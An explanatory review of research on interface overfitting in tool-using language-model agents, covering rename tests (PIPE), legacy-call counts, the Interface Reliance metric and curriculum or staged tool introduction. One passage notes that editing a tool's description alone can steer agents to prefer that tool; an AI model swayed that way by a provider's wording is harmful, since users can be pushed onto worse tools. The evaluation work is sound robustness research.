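# Curriculum learning and staged tool introduction as remedies for tool-interface overfitting in language-model agents

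## Interface overfitting and the proposal to train with fewer tools at once

Language-model agents carry out tasks by operating other software, such as searching an online shop or querying a database. Developers often train them on recordings of successful work. This can lead to interface overfitting, in which an agent depends on the names and formats its tools had in the recordings and fails when a developer renames a tool, even though the task and the tool's behaviour have not changed. One proposed remedy is to have the agent learn fewer tools at once, either through a curriculum, which orders the training material, or through staged tool introduction, which starts with a small set of tools and adds the others later.

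Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of this failure in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*. Their agent was trained in WebShop, a simulated online shop, with two actions, search and click. For the test, the researchers renamed these find and press and listed the new names in the agent's instructions. Given the task of finding a men's dress shirt that meets several requirements, the agent reasons that it should select the matching filters and outputs click[delft]. The shop returns an error message saying that click is invalid and that the agent should use press. The agent then tries another filter with the old verb, click[xx-large], and gets the same message. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, an agent likewise keeps issuing "go to" after error messages saying to use "navigate to".

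Gu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate a failure that is much more common in some models than in others. On the renamed shop, a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model made about four outdated calls per task, while a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made almost none.

### Agents, tools and training

A language model on its own produces only text. In their survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain that tools give this text an effect outside the model. A tool is any function the agent can invoke, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The model invokes it by writing a tool call, which is text in an agreed format such as forecast(city, date) with the values filled in. The surrounding software parses the call, runs the function and returns the result, called an observation. The model reads the observation and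 writes its next call. This repeats until the agent finishes the task or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

The model finds out which tools it has from its prompt. The tool interface consists of the tools' names, descriptions and argument formats, and the order in which the prompt lists them. The interface can change without changing what the tools do. In the renamed shop, software translated "press" back into "click" before the call reached the shop, and the shop's own code stayed the same. The prompt still described what each action does, so the agent had all the information it needed to use the new names.

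Developers can get an agent to use tools by prompting alone, which leaves the model's weights fixed, or by training it. In trajectory fine-tuning, a stronger model (the teacher) works through a set of tasks while developers record its observations and calls. Each recorded sequence is a trajectory. The developers may filter out poor trajectories before training the target model to reproduce the teacher's outputs step by step. The title of Gu and colleagues' paper calls this method "Trajectory-SFT", where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning from task rewards, the model makes its own attempts instead of copying recorded ones. A scoring rule rewards successful attempts, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded outputs more likely.

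Neither method checks how the agent arrived at the right call. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) argue in *One Task, Many Interfaces* that if the interface never changes during training, an agent that reads the tool descriptions will make the same calls and earn the same reward as one that relies on a familiar name or a position in the list. The training objective therefore does not favour reading the descriptions. The same applies to imitation, because a model that has memorised "click" reproduces the teacher's trajectory just as well as one that understands what clicking does. An interface shortcut is a rule of this kind, which depends on surface form and succeeds in training without using the description. An ordinary benchmark score will not reveal the shortcut if the benchmark uses the interface from training.

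### What interface overfitting is, and what it is not

Interface overfitting is dependence on the training interface that makes an agent fail when the interface changes but the task does not. "Overfitting" usually means that a model has fitted the noise in its training examples and does badly on new ones, but an agent with an interface shortcut may do well on new examples. It can shop for products it didn't see in training, as long as the action is still called `click`. When Tajdini and colleagues repeated the WebShop renaming on AgentLM-7B, a publicly released agent fine-tuned on trajectories, its reward fell from 78.9 to 5.5.

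The opposite failure also occurs, in which an agent handles changes to the prompt but fails at new tasks. In a Stanford course report, Liu and Sjoqvist describe an agent trained by reinforcement learning in BabyAI, a simple grid world. It coped with superficial changes to the prompt but did badly in ALFWorld, where it kept acting on the nearest plausible object although the tasks require several steps. A single student project is thin evidence, but it is enough to show that an agent can have either weakness without the other. Higher task accuracy therefore doesn't show that a training method has reduced interface dependence, which has to be tested by changing the interface.

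### Why tool interfaces change after training

Interface overfitting matters because many tools change their interfaces. A large share of tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a provider runs a "server" that offers a set of tools to any compatible agent. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the published versions of 515 such servers. Of the tools present in the first versions, 32.5% had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% had disappeared or become deprecated. Successive releases also tended to have more tools, more parameters and longer descriptions.

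Only some of these changes are renames. In the packaged servers that Liu and colleagues studied, the most common changes were rewritten tool descriptions and new tools. An agent that chooses tools by name will miss the rewritten descriptions and tend to overlook a new tool that does the job better. The team also built modified versions of 123 servers and tested 12 models on them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since superseded, lost 13.7% and 14.4% of their task performance. These losses cannot be attributed to interface overfitting alone, because some modifications changed what the tools do, and neither model had trained specifically on the original servers.

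A revision can also change what a tool call does without causing an error. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) documents a case in GitHub's MCP server, where an agent can create a code repository by supplying only a name. Version 1.3 made the new repository public, but version 1.4 makes it private in response to the same call. Unlike the shopping agent, an agent that writes this call from habit would get no error message or other sign in the exchange that the result differs from the one it got in training.

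Deployed agents also use several providers at once. Tasks in *MCPEvol-Bench* need tools from 3.76 servers on average. Two providers may offer nearly the same function under different names, at different cost or speed, and the name an agent knows from training may belong to the worse one. Tajdini and colleagues built test cases around this pattern. They also note that someone can exploit it, since editing a tool's description alone can make agents prefer that tool over its equivalents.

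### Curriculum learning

The proposal to limit the number of tools draws on an older idea, that training should progress from simple to complex. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) named the idea in *Curriculum Learning*. They were inspired by schooling and by "shaping", in which animal trainers build up a complex behaviour through simpler ones. In machine learning, they traced the idea to the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, who reported in 1993 that a small neural network learned a simple grammar when it began with limited resources and expanded them gradually. Other researchers later disputed that result.

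Bengio and colleagues also gave a formal definition. Let P(z) be the full distribution of training examples z that the learner should eventually master. At stage λ of training, which runs from 0 to 1, each example has a weight W_λ(z) between 0 and 1, and the learner trains on the distribution

Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) P(z).

The sequence is a curriculum if no weight ever falls as λ rises and if the entropy of Q_λ, a measure of the variety of the examples, keeps increasing. At λ = 1 every weight is 1 and the learner trains on the full distribution. The definition does not specify what makes an example easy, so staged tool introduction can fit it without any claim about difficulty. Trajectories that use a tool have weight zero until that tool is introduced, and then they gain weight. A schedule that dropped the old tools whenever it introduced new ones would not fit, because some weights would fall.

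One of the 2009 experiments resembles adding tools in stages. It trained a small language model on five-word windows of Wikipedia text. The first pass used only windows made up of the 5,000 most frequent words, and each later pass added 5,000 more words, up to 20,000. The score was the average logarithm of the rank the model gave to the correct last word, so lower is better. The staged model scored 2.78, against 2.83 for a model trained on the whole vocabulary from the start, a small but statistically significant difference. However, the experiment measured accuracy on words that were spelled the same in training and testing, so it doesn't show how a staged learner handles new names.

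Results on today's language models are mixed even for accuracy. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) found that easy-to-hard order had no consistent advantage over random order when models were fine-tuned on arithmetic and logic problems. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the best order for mathematics problems depends on the model and the task. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) covers the earlier phase of training on general text and associates an ordered curriculum with steadier training, mainly in small models.

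### The proposal and its status

Gu and colleagues arrived at their proposal by comparing environments. Fine-tuned agents seemed to withstand renaming better in "loose" environments, which have few tools and plenty of recorded interaction, than in "high-pressure" ones, which have many tools and little data for each. Their explanation is that an agent cannot learn the meaning of many functions from limited data, so it relies on surface patterns that happen to accompany success.

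If that explanation is right, developers could provide more supervision for each tool, through more or longer trajectories, or limit how much the agent has to learn at a time. Gu and colleagues describe the second remedy only in a phrase in an appendix, "reducing simultaneous tool complexity during training (e.g., curriculum learning or staged tool introduction)". They do not say how many tools a stage should contain, which should come first, or when the next stage should begin.

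The paper also suggests splitting complex trajectories that use several tools into simpler ones that each focus on one tool. A recording in which the agent walks to a desk, picks up a CD and switches on a lamp might become separate exercises in walking, picking up and switching on. The paper presents this as a way to increase supervision per tool, but splitting alone adds no tool calls, so the agent sees each tool as often as before, in a simpler setting.

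In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu and colleagues propose these remedies but do not test them. They trained no agent on a curriculum, on staged tools or on split trajectories, and the environments they compared differ in many ways besides the number of tools. They write only that robustness "may require" such measures. The February preprint's abstract said that trajectory fine-tuning "substantially amplifies" interface shortcuts, but the abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning makes the weaker claim that it "can amplify" them, with sharp losses "in several environments".

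Training with fewer tools may also not be enough, because Tajdini and colleagues' argument about equal rewards holds for a set of any size. If an early stage contains only search and click, and those names never vary, memorising the names still works as well as reading the descriptions, and may be easier with so few to remember. The agent went on clicking in WebShop, which has only those two actions. On the other hand, an agent with fewer tools to learn might have more opportunity to connect each tool with its effects, and that knowledge might survive a change of name. Both accounts are plausible, and choosing between them would take an experiment.

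### Three meanings of "fewer tools at once"

Such an experiment would first have to define "fewer tools at once." The phrase can refer to the number of tools in the prompt, in the training run so far, or in the task, and a schedule can lower one of these numbers while the others stay high.

The candidate set is the set of tools offered in one prompt. An agent could train on a thousand tools and never see more than five together. A small candidate set gives the agent fewer descriptions to compare and fewer wrong tools to choose from. It also gives the agent less reason to read the descriptions, and when the set contains only one tool, the agent can choose correctly without reading its description.

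Staged tool introduction temporarily limits how many different tools the agent has been trained to use. By the last stage it has trained with all of them, so any lasting benefit has to come from what it learned in earlier stages. The candidate set does not have to grow with each stage, since a developer could list every tool in the prompt from the start and hold back the trajectories that use the later ones.

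The number of tools a task requires is a separate quantity. Splitting trajectories lowers it, even if every prompt still lists all the tools.

The servers in *MCPEvol-Bench*, for example, provide 1,272 tools in total. In an average task, the agent has access to 25.9 of them and makes 4.37 calls, so the task cannot need more than four or five different tools.

The distinction affects how much support the proposal has. Gu and colleagues counted the actions available in each environment, which are listed in the agent's prompt. But each of their AgentGym models trained on one pooled collection of trajectories and was then tested on all ten environments. Staged introduction would change the number of tools a model meets over the whole training run, and that number was the same for every environment in the comparison.

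## How to measure an agent's dependence on its training interface

A researcher can measure interface dependence by changing the interface, keeping the tasks the same and comparing the agent's scores. Gu and colleagues' protocol for this, PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), produces a rename test. They also used two measures of behaviour. The first, legacy calls, is how often an agent uses a name that no longer works. The second, Interface Reliance (IR), compares how often it uses an old name and an equivalent new one when the prompt offers both. The measures often agree, but for one agent the rename test shows near-total dependence while IR shows none.

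### How PIPE renames tools

PIPE puts a layer of software between the agent and its environment, such as the simulated shop. The test then runs as follows:

1. The layer replaces the original action names with new ones in the agent's prompt and in every observation that the environment returns.
2. The agent writes a call with a new name.
3. The layer translates the call back to the original name and passes it to the environment, which runs it as usual.
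4. If the agent writes an original name instead, the layer rejects the call and returns an error message.

Because the environment does not change, a developer can add the test to an existing benchmark. Without the rejections in step 4, an agent could ignore the new names and score as well as before. An agent that uses an old name loses only one round if the error message gives the new name and the agent switches to it.

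Every agent attempts the tasks with three sets of action names. In TextCraft, a text game based on crafting in Minecraft, the original names are get, inventory and craft. The synonym version uses take, bag and make, and the token version uses z1, z2 and z3. Synonyms test whether the agent depends on the exact words from training. Tokens carry no meaning, so the agent has to work out each tool's function from the rest of the prompt. Several reviewers checked that each synonym described the same action and made the task neither easier nor harder.

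If s₀ is the score with the original names, s₁ the score with synonyms and s₂ the score with tokens, the average change is

Δ = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − s₀.

A negative Δ means that the agent did worse after the renaming, and the rename drop is the size of that loss. For example, AgentLM-14b, a larger version of AgentLM-7B, scored 61.2 in AgentBench's version of WebShop with the original names, 4.44 with synonyms and 3.08 with tokens. The two renamed scores average 3.76, so Δ is −57.44 and the rename drop is 57.44 points. (An earlier formula in the same paper subtracts in the opposite order, which reverses the sign.)

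The average can hide large differences between the two renamed versions. In the same shop, GPT-5-mini scored 36.2 with the original names, 34.2 with synonyms and 1.25 with tokens. In another version of the shop, a fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B showed the opposite pattern, falling from 85.76 to 50.57 with synonyms but only to 74.95 with tokens. Test results should therefore include both scores as well as Δ.

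PIPE also changes text other than the tool names. In TextCraft, it replaces matching words throughout the prompt, so the token version tells the agent to "look-up the game z2 by z2". Gu and colleagues write that their prompts keep a detailed description of every function, but the TextCraft prompt's only explanation of z1 is that the agent can "z1 an object (ingredients) from the z2 or the environment". Such a prompt is harder for any agent to understand, whatever its training, so a drop in performance after renaming means little without a comparison agent that has not trained on the original names.

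In some environments, PIPE renames only parts of the output format, so the results provide little evidence about dependence on tool names. For ALFWorld in AgentBench, it changes the labels before the agent's reasoning and action from "THOUGHT" and "ACTION" to "THINK" and "MOVE", but the household actions keep their names. It changes only the label "Action:" in Wordle, a word-guessing game, and only the word that opens a code block in SQLGym, a set of database problems.

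### What renaming did to trained and untrained agents

Gu and colleagues applied PIPE to 16 environments, six from AgentBench and ten from AgentGym. Both are collections of simulated tasks such as shopping, household chores, database queries and games. The score is the percentage of tasks the agent completes in most environments, and a reward in the others.

The AgentGym results are better evidence than the AgentBench results. For AgentBench, Gu and colleagues compared three OpenAI models with Agent-FLAN and three sizes of AgentLM, which other teams had fine-tuned on AgentBench trajectories. That comparison mixes the effect of trajectory fine-tuning with every other difference between the models, including age, since AgentLM builds on Llama 2 from 2023. For AgentGym, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned two Gemma 3 models and two Qwen3 models themselves and tested each one before and after, so the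 trained and untrained agents differ only in the fine-tuning. "Untrained" means only that a model has not been fine-tuned on these trajectories.

The clearest result comes from SciWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. The four fine-tuned models lost 21 to 31 points when their actions were renamed, compared with 4 to 7 points before fine-tuning. In AgentGym's version of ALFWorld, the fine-tuned models lost 14 to 24 points. Before fine-tuning, two of them lost a little and two improved.

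Most changes for untrained models were small, and some were improvements. Several of the larger ones come from very small test sets. For instance, renaming seemed to raise the untrained Gemma 3 4B by an average of 25 points in the Movie environment, but that environment has only 20 tasks. The model solved three more of them with synonyms and seven more with tokens. GPT-5-mini's losses are harder to attribute to small test sets. Besides its collapse with tokens in AgentBench's shop, it fell from 21.9 to about 7 in AgentGym's shop with either kind of new name. Evidently a model can lose most of its score after a rename even if it wasn't fine-tuned on the benchmark's trajectories.

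The drop in score after renaming also depends on the agent's score with the original names. In AgentBench's ALFWorld, Agent-FLAN lost nothing because it had already scored zero, while AgentLM-7b lost only five points but fell to zero.

The before-and-after design offers a way around this problem, which is to ask how much of the gain from training survives the renaming. The paper's scores give very different answers for different environments:

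- In SciWorld, fine-tuning raised Gemma 3 12B by 46 points with the original names and by 21 points with the new ones, so a little under half of the gain survived.
- In AgentGym's WebShop, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B by 76 points with the original names and by 69 with the new ones. Nearly all of what it learned carried over.
- In AgentGym's ALFWorld, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B by 5 points with the original names and lowered it by 12.5 with the new ones. The larger Qwen3 model shows the same pattern, with a gain of 4.5 and a loss of 7.

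Gu and colleagues describe the general pattern as partial transfer, in which training teaches the agent something about the tools and also makes it more dependent on their names. This description fits SciWorld well. It is too favorable for the two Qwen3 models in ALFWorld, because a developer who expected the tool names to change would have done better not to train those models.

### Counting legacy calls

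A rename drop shows that an agent does worse when its tools are renamed, but not why. Legacy calls, in which the agent keeps using a tool's old name, give more direct evidence, because the prompt no longer contains that name and the agent must have got it from somewhere else.

In SciWorld with synonyms, the fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B averaged 13.22 legacy calls per task, and the fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B averaged 8.27. The two fine-tuned Qwen3 models averaged slightly fewer than four. Before fine-tuning, none of the four models averaged more than 0.15. All four fine-tuned models made more legacy calls with tokens than with synonyms, which suggests that an agent falls back on old names more often when the new names are uninformative.

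That explanation does not hold everywhere. In AgentGym's WebShop, the fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B made about four legacy calls per task with synonyms but only 0.09 with tokens. Its scores also fell much further with synonyms. Perhaps "press" is close enough to "click" to lead the model to use the old verb, while z2 is not, but no experiment has tested this.

Legacy calls can also come from a model's general training. In SQLGym with synonyms, Gemma 3 4B made 6.91 legacy calls per task before fine-tuning and 0.41 after. The "legacy name" here is the ordinary marker for a block of SQL code, which appears often in the public text that models are trained on. A developer should therefore compare an agent's count with the same model's count before fine-tuning.

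The opposite error is also possible, since an agent can fail after a rename without using an old name. The fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B fell from 60 to 45 and 25 in the Movie environment without making any legacy calls. GPT-5-mini also made none in AgentGym's WebShop, where it lost about two thirds of its score.

Raw counts also grow with the number of rounds, so a single early failure can add many legacy calls if the agent keeps repeating itself. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu et al., 2026) uses a score that levels off. If n is the number of invalid attempts an agent repeats after a tool fails, its score is e^−(n−1). One attempt gives a score of 1, which counts as immediate adaptation. Two attempts give 0.37 and four give 0.05, after which further repeats barely change the score. The score is suited to measuring whether an agent adapts at all, while the raw count is better for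 estimating how many rounds it wastes.

### Interface Reliance

To calculate IR, Gu and colleagues offer the agent both the old and new names for every action and record which it chooses, whereas the rename test removes the old names. In the KnowledgeGraph environment, for example, the prompt lists get_relations with list_relations beneath it as an alias. Both names run the same function, so an agent that reads the prompt has no practical reason to prefer either.

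Suppose there are K tasks, and in task k the agent uses original names o_k times and synonyms s_k times. Then

IR = exp[ (1/K) Σ log( (o_k + α) / (s_k + α) ) ],

where the sum runs over all the tasks. The constant α, which is 1 in the main results, prevents division by zero when the agent never uses a synonym. An IR of 1 means no preference, and an IR of 3 means that the agent uses the original name about three times as often as the synonym in a typical task.

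The formula takes the logarithm of each task's ratio, averages the logarithms and converts the result back. This is the geometric mean of the ratios. Gu and colleagues explain their choice with two kinds of task that they saw when GPT-3.5-turbo worked in BabyAI, the grid world. In one, the agent made a single call and used the synonym. In the other, it made 20 calls and used the original name every time. With α = 1 the ratios are

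(0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and (20 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 21.

The arithmetic mean is 10.75, which comes almost entirely from the longer task. The geometric mean is √(0.5 × 21), or about 3.2. Agents tend to keep using whichever name they chose first, so the 20 calls are closer to one decision repeated 20 times than to 20 separate decisions. The geometric mean reduces the effect of that repetition but doesn't remove it.

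The arithmetic mean can also indicate a preference where none exists. An agent that makes ten calls by the old name in half its tasks and ten by the new name in the other half has no overall preference. Its ratios are 11 and 1/11. Their geometric mean is 1, but their arithmetic mean is about 5.5.

Gu and colleagues published a table of arithmetic means to show how unstable such means are, but the table seems to contain an error. It gives 0.25 for the fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B in SciWorld, where the model's IR, a geometric mean, is 7.69. The arithmetic mean of positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean, so the two figures cannot come from the same ratios. Gu and colleagues may have divided synonyms by originals when computing the table. The argument for the geometric mean does not depend on these figures.

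#### Why the test needs two prompt orders

An agent might choose a name just because it comes first in the prompt, so Gu and colleagues ran every task twice, once with the original names first and once with the synonyms first, and combined the results.

Tajdini and colleagues found that such order effects can be strong. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on tool lists with one added near-duplicate, then asked it to choose the cheaper or faster of two equivalent tools. It made the correct call 70.8% of the time when the right tool came before the other, and 16.5% when it came after. A version trained on shuffled lists did better when the right tool came after. Because the bias can favor either position, researchers have to test both orders rather than assume which one the model prefers.

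The paper describes two ways of combining the runs. The method in the main text is to average the counts from both runs and then calculate IR, while the method in an appendix is to calculate a logarithmic score for each run and average those. The results can differ a lot. If an agent uses the original name 20 times in one run and the synonym once in the other, averaging the counts gives a ratio of 7.3, and averaging the logarithms gives 3.2. The appendix's method better fits the reason for using a geometric mean, because a long run cannot outweigh a short one so easily.

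#### Results and the problem of scale

In SciWorld, IR for the four models ranged from 0.22 to 0.88 before fine-tuning, so all four initially preferred the synonyms. After fine-tuning, it ranged from 2.65 to 7.69. Gemma 3 12B moved from 0.22 to 4.20, a much larger shift than is apparent from its final IR alone. In Wordle, IR was close to 1 before and after training.

Models can also favour original names before any fine-tuning. GPT-3.5-turbo had an IR of 2.72 in AgentBench's OperatingSystem environment, where the agent works in a Linux command line and the choice includes "bash" and "exec", probably because "bash" is very common in text about Linux. As with legacy calls, the change in IR during fine-tuning is more informative than the final value.

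IR is also hard to compare across environments, because its maximum depends on how many calls a task takes. When α = 1, an agent that makes n calls and always uses the old name gets a ratio of n + 1, which is 2 for a task with one call and 21 for a task with 20. IR also depends on α. AgentLM-13b has an IR of 29.81 in AgentBench's ALFWorld with α = 0.5, 15.50 with α = 1 and 8.34 with α = 2. An agent that used only the old names, about 14.5 times per task, would produce almost exactly these three values, so 15.50 is close to the maximum for tasks of that length. Also reporting the percentage of calls that used the old name would make such results easier to interpret.

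### Where the measures disagree

The following table compares the measures for several agents that Gu and colleagues tested. AgentLM-14b in the score table and AgentLM-13b in the IR table are presumably the same model, since Llama 2 has a 13-billion-parameter version but no 14-billion one.

| Agent and environment | Original names | Synonyms | Tokens | IR (α = 1) | Legacy calls per task (synonyms / tokens) |
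|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, untrained, SciWorld | 48.33 | 41.85 | 41.71 | 0.88 | 0.15 / 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 4B, trained, SciWorld | 82.23 | 52.99 | 51.17 | 7.69 | 13.22 / 14.27 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, ALFWorld (AgentGym) | 46 | 47 | 52 | 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained, ALFWorld (AgentGym) | 51 | 36.5 | 37.5 | 1.42 | 0.83 / 0.39 |
| AgentLM-13b, ALFWorld (AgentBench) | 40 | 30 | 0 | 15.50 | no figure |
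| AgentLM-13b, WebShop (AgentBench) | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 | 1.00 | no figure |

The measures agree in the four AgentGym rows but not in the AgentLM rows. In ALFWorld, AgentLM-13b uses the old output labels almost exclusively when it has a choice, yet it keeps three quarters of its score when synonyms replace them. Both results are possible because IR measures which name an agent prefers, while the rename test measures whether it can manage without the old one.

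The WebShop results are more puzzling. AgentLM-13b's score collapses when the actions are renamed, yet its IR is 1.00, which should mean that it uses the new names as readily as the old. The 70-billion-parameter version's score also falls, from 50.2 to 2.33 and 0, yet its IR is 0.93. A fault in PIPE is unlikely to explain the collapse, because Tajdini and colleagues saw the same collapse when they renamed the actions for the 7-billion-parameter version.

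The IR of exactly 1.00 at all three values of α may be an artifact of the formula. If an agent makes no valid calls in a task, both counts are zero and the ratio is (0 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1, the same as if it had used both names equally. AgentLM was not trained on prompts with two names for each action, so it may have made few valid calls when given them. Enough tasks without valid calls would push IR towards 1 however strongly the agent depended on the old names. But the result also fits an agent with no preference between the names, or one that always takes whichever name comes first.

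This is conjecture, since Gu and colleagues published IR without the raw counts behind it, but the error is a realistic one. Wang and Sang's *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) found that evaluation software can report zero tool calls when the model has written text in the form of a call but not in the format the software expects. In one of their training experiments, changing only the component that reads the calls raised the number of tools the software ran from 10 to 16,844.

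Researchers could settle the WebShop question with little work by reporting how many tasks had no valid calls, recalculating IR without those tasks, and reading a sample of the agent's raw output. They should also report the task score in the two-name runs, because if AgentLM fails at most tasks there as well, its IR of 1 is not a sign of flexibility. Until someone does this, an IR near 1 is weak evidence that an agent does not depend on its training interface, and the rename drop should take priority over it.

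### Shortcuts that renaming does not reveal

An agent can pass a rename test and still ignore the tool descriptions. PIPE renames the tools but keeps them in the same order, so an agent that chooses by position in the list can still pick the right one. An agent may also rely on the everyday meaning of a name, in which case it would handle "find" in place of "search" without reading either tool's description.

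Two other tests put names and descriptions in conflict. Tajdini and colleagues swapped the names of WebShop's two actions. Reward fell to zero for both AgentLM-7B and a version they had retrained to handle new names, even though the retrained version had performed well with synonyms. Lv and colleagues used a "semantic trap", in which a tool keeps its familiar name but its description now forbids the agent to use it. An agent that calls the tool anyway has either not used the description or given the name more weight.

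Tests like these are harsher than most changes an agent will meet in practice, and an agent can fail them without having overfit to its training interface. The Qwen2.5-7B model that Lv and colleagues used lost 29.8 percentage points of accuracy on the semantic trap before any fine-tuning on the test's tools, but fine-tuning on trajectories made the loss much larger.

### Following the measures during training

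The results so far are for fully trained agents, but Gu and colleagues also tracked a few models during training, saving a copy of each (a checkpoint) after every pass through the data (an epoch). They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for eight epochs on the AgentBench trajectories used for AgentLM and tested every checkpoint in two environments. They published the results as curves without exact figures.

In DataBase, where the agent answers questions by writing database queries, the early epochs raised the score with the original names but lowered it with the new ones, and IR rose. A developer who watched only the score with the original names would have seen steady progress while the agent became more dependent on its interface. With further training, the scores with the new names recovered, the gap between the original and new names narrowed, and IR fell slightly.

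In OperatingSystem, the recovery was weaker and appeared mainly with tokens, which are names without meaning. Gu and colleagues conclude that a shortcut is harder to overcome when names have no meaning, but their result seems to suggest the opposite.

There was no such recovery on SciWorld. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B on its trajectories for eight epochs, and the gap between original and renamed scores lasted to the end in both models. IR stayed high throughout, and was higher for Gemma than for Qwen. More training of the same kind evidently does not fix the problem in every environment, but it is hard to know which pattern is more typical from only two or three environments and a few models.

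Lv and colleagues partially checked this with different tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 examples of questions about places, such as finding a location from a telephone number, and saved a checkpoint every 200 steps. The accuracy lost to the semantic trap was 67.7 points after 200 steps, 53.9 after 400, 51.3 after 600 and 50.4 after 800. The loss was therefore largest at the first checkpoint and shrank afterwards, although the paper describes robustness as declining with training. The final loss was still about 20 points larger than before fine-tuning.

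Gu and colleagues trained the models in the main AgentGym results for one epoch, so if other environments behave like DataBase, some of the drops after renaming may come from stopping training early. The eight-epoch runs make that explanation unlikely for SciWorld.

A developer who chooses the checkpoint with the best ordinary score may therefore choose one that is unusually fragile. Suppose one checkpoint scores 60 with the original names and 30 with new ones, while another scores 58 and 50. The first has the higher ordinary score, but the second is the better choice for almost any agent whose tools might change. The developer can guard against this by running the rename test at every checkpoint and setting a minimum renamed score. The final evaluation should then use a fresh set of names, since the developer has already selected the agent for doing well on the earlier set.

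Comparisons between training methods need the same care, because a staged schedule may give the agent more or fewer passes through each tool's trajectories than ordinary training does. If a researcher tests each agent only once, at the end of training, a difference in rename drop could come from the amount of training instead of the staging.

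## Does the number of tools explain the dependence?

The proposal to train with fewer tools at once assumes that agents become dependent on an interface because they have to learn many tools together. Gu and colleagues inferred this from differences between their test environments, but their results support it only weakly. Across the ten AgentGym environments, renaming tended to reduce fine-tuned models' performance more where they had more tools to learn. That tendency comes entirely from two environments, SciWorld and ALFWorld, which also have the longest tasks.

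### Loose and high-pressure environments

Gu and colleagues hypothesize that agents learn what their functions (the paper's word for tools) do in "loose" environments, which have few functions and plenty of data, but learn shortcuts in "high-pressure" ones. This assumes that an agent needs fewer examples to learn a function's name than to learn its effects.

Gu and colleagues' main examples of high pressure are SciWorld, with 26 functions ranging from "look around" to "flush", and ALFWorld, with 13. After renaming, the four fine-tuned models lost an average of 26 points in SciWorld and 19 in ALFWorld. The low-pressure examples are SQLGym and TextCraft. SQLGym has one function and 3,000 trajectories, and the models lost nothing there. TextCraft has three functions and only 374 trajectories, but each trajectory lasts eight rounds. The models lost about six points there, hardly more than the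 five they had lost before fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues also add DataBase, from AgentBench, which has two functions and 538 trajectories. Most of the fine-tuned agents lost little there.

Another appendix of the same paper offers a different explanation. When few actions are available, an agent that has memorised the wrong name can easily find the right one, so renaming does little damage. In that case, small environments make memorisation harder to detect rather than preventing it. The benefit of staged tool introduction might last as the developer adds tools if training with few tools produces real understanding, but if it only hides the memorisation, the dependence could reappear as soon as the agent faces the full set.

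### All ten AgentGym environments

Gu and colleagues cite only some of their environments in support of the hypothesis. The table covers all ten in AgentGym. Its last two columns show the average change in score when the tools were renamed, for the same four models, first after fine-tuning and then before it.

| Environment | Functions | Trajectories | Trajectories per function | Rounds per trajectory | Change after renaming, fine-tuned | Change after renaming, before fine-tuning |
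|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 26 | 2,120 | 82 | 19.9 | −26.2 | −5.8 |
| Weather | 19 | 311 | 16 | 5.5 | −5.6 | −2.5 |
| ALFWorld | 13 | 2,420 | 186 | 13.3 | −18.9 | +0.5 |
| BabyAI | 8 | 810 | 101 | 5.7 | −4.1 | +4.8 |
| MAZE | 4 | 215 | 54 | 4.3 | +1.5 | −4.0 |
| TextCraft | 3 | 374 | 125 | 8.0 | −5.8 | −5.0 |
| WebShop | 2 | 3,930 | 1,965 | 5.1 | −10.5 | −3.6 |
| Movie | 1 | 215 | 215 | 3.9 | −8.1 | +3.8 |
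| Wordle | 1 | 955 | 955 | 4.2 | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| SQLGym | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1.0 | +0.1 | −4.6 |

The rank correlation between the number of functions and the size of the drop after fine-tuning is 0.42, on a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). The hypothesis predicts a positive correlation, but with only ten environments the approximate 95% interval is very wide, from −0.3 to 0.8. Without SciWorld and ALFWorld, the correlation is −0.05.

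The hypothesis also predicts smaller drops where the agent has more data for each function, but the rank correlation between trajectories per function and the size of the drop is −0.01. Subtracting the drop each model showed before fine-tuning, to isolate the effect of training, changes the two correlations only to 0.48 and −0.12.

The number of trajectories may be a poor measure of data, since a long trajectory contains more practice than a short one, and Gu and colleagues count long interactions as rich supervision. Multiplying trajectories by rounds gives about 1,600 recorded rounds per function for SciWorld and about 2,500 for ALFWorld, compared with about 1,000 for TextCraft. By this measure, both high-pressure examples offer more practice per function than one of the loose examples. Across all ten environments, the correlation between rounds per function and the size of the drop is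 0.25, which is weak but opposite to the direction expected under the hypothesis.

These are averages, so some functions may have very little data even in an environment with plenty overall. In SciWorld, for example, an agent probably moves between places far more often than it uses the flush action. A better analysis would compare functions within one environment, to see whether agents keep using the old names of the rare functions or the common ones. Gu and colleagues did not publish the counts needed for this comparison.

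### Environments that do not fit

The hypothesis predicts heavy use of old names in Weather, which should be the clearest case of high pressure because it has 19 functions and only 16 trajectories for each, by far the fewest of any environment. Yet the four models lost less than six points on average, and none made more than 0.05 legacy calls per task. When the prompt offered both old and new names, three of the four did not favor the old ones. These results are only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because Weather has just 20 test tasks and fine-tuning lowered the original score of three of the models.

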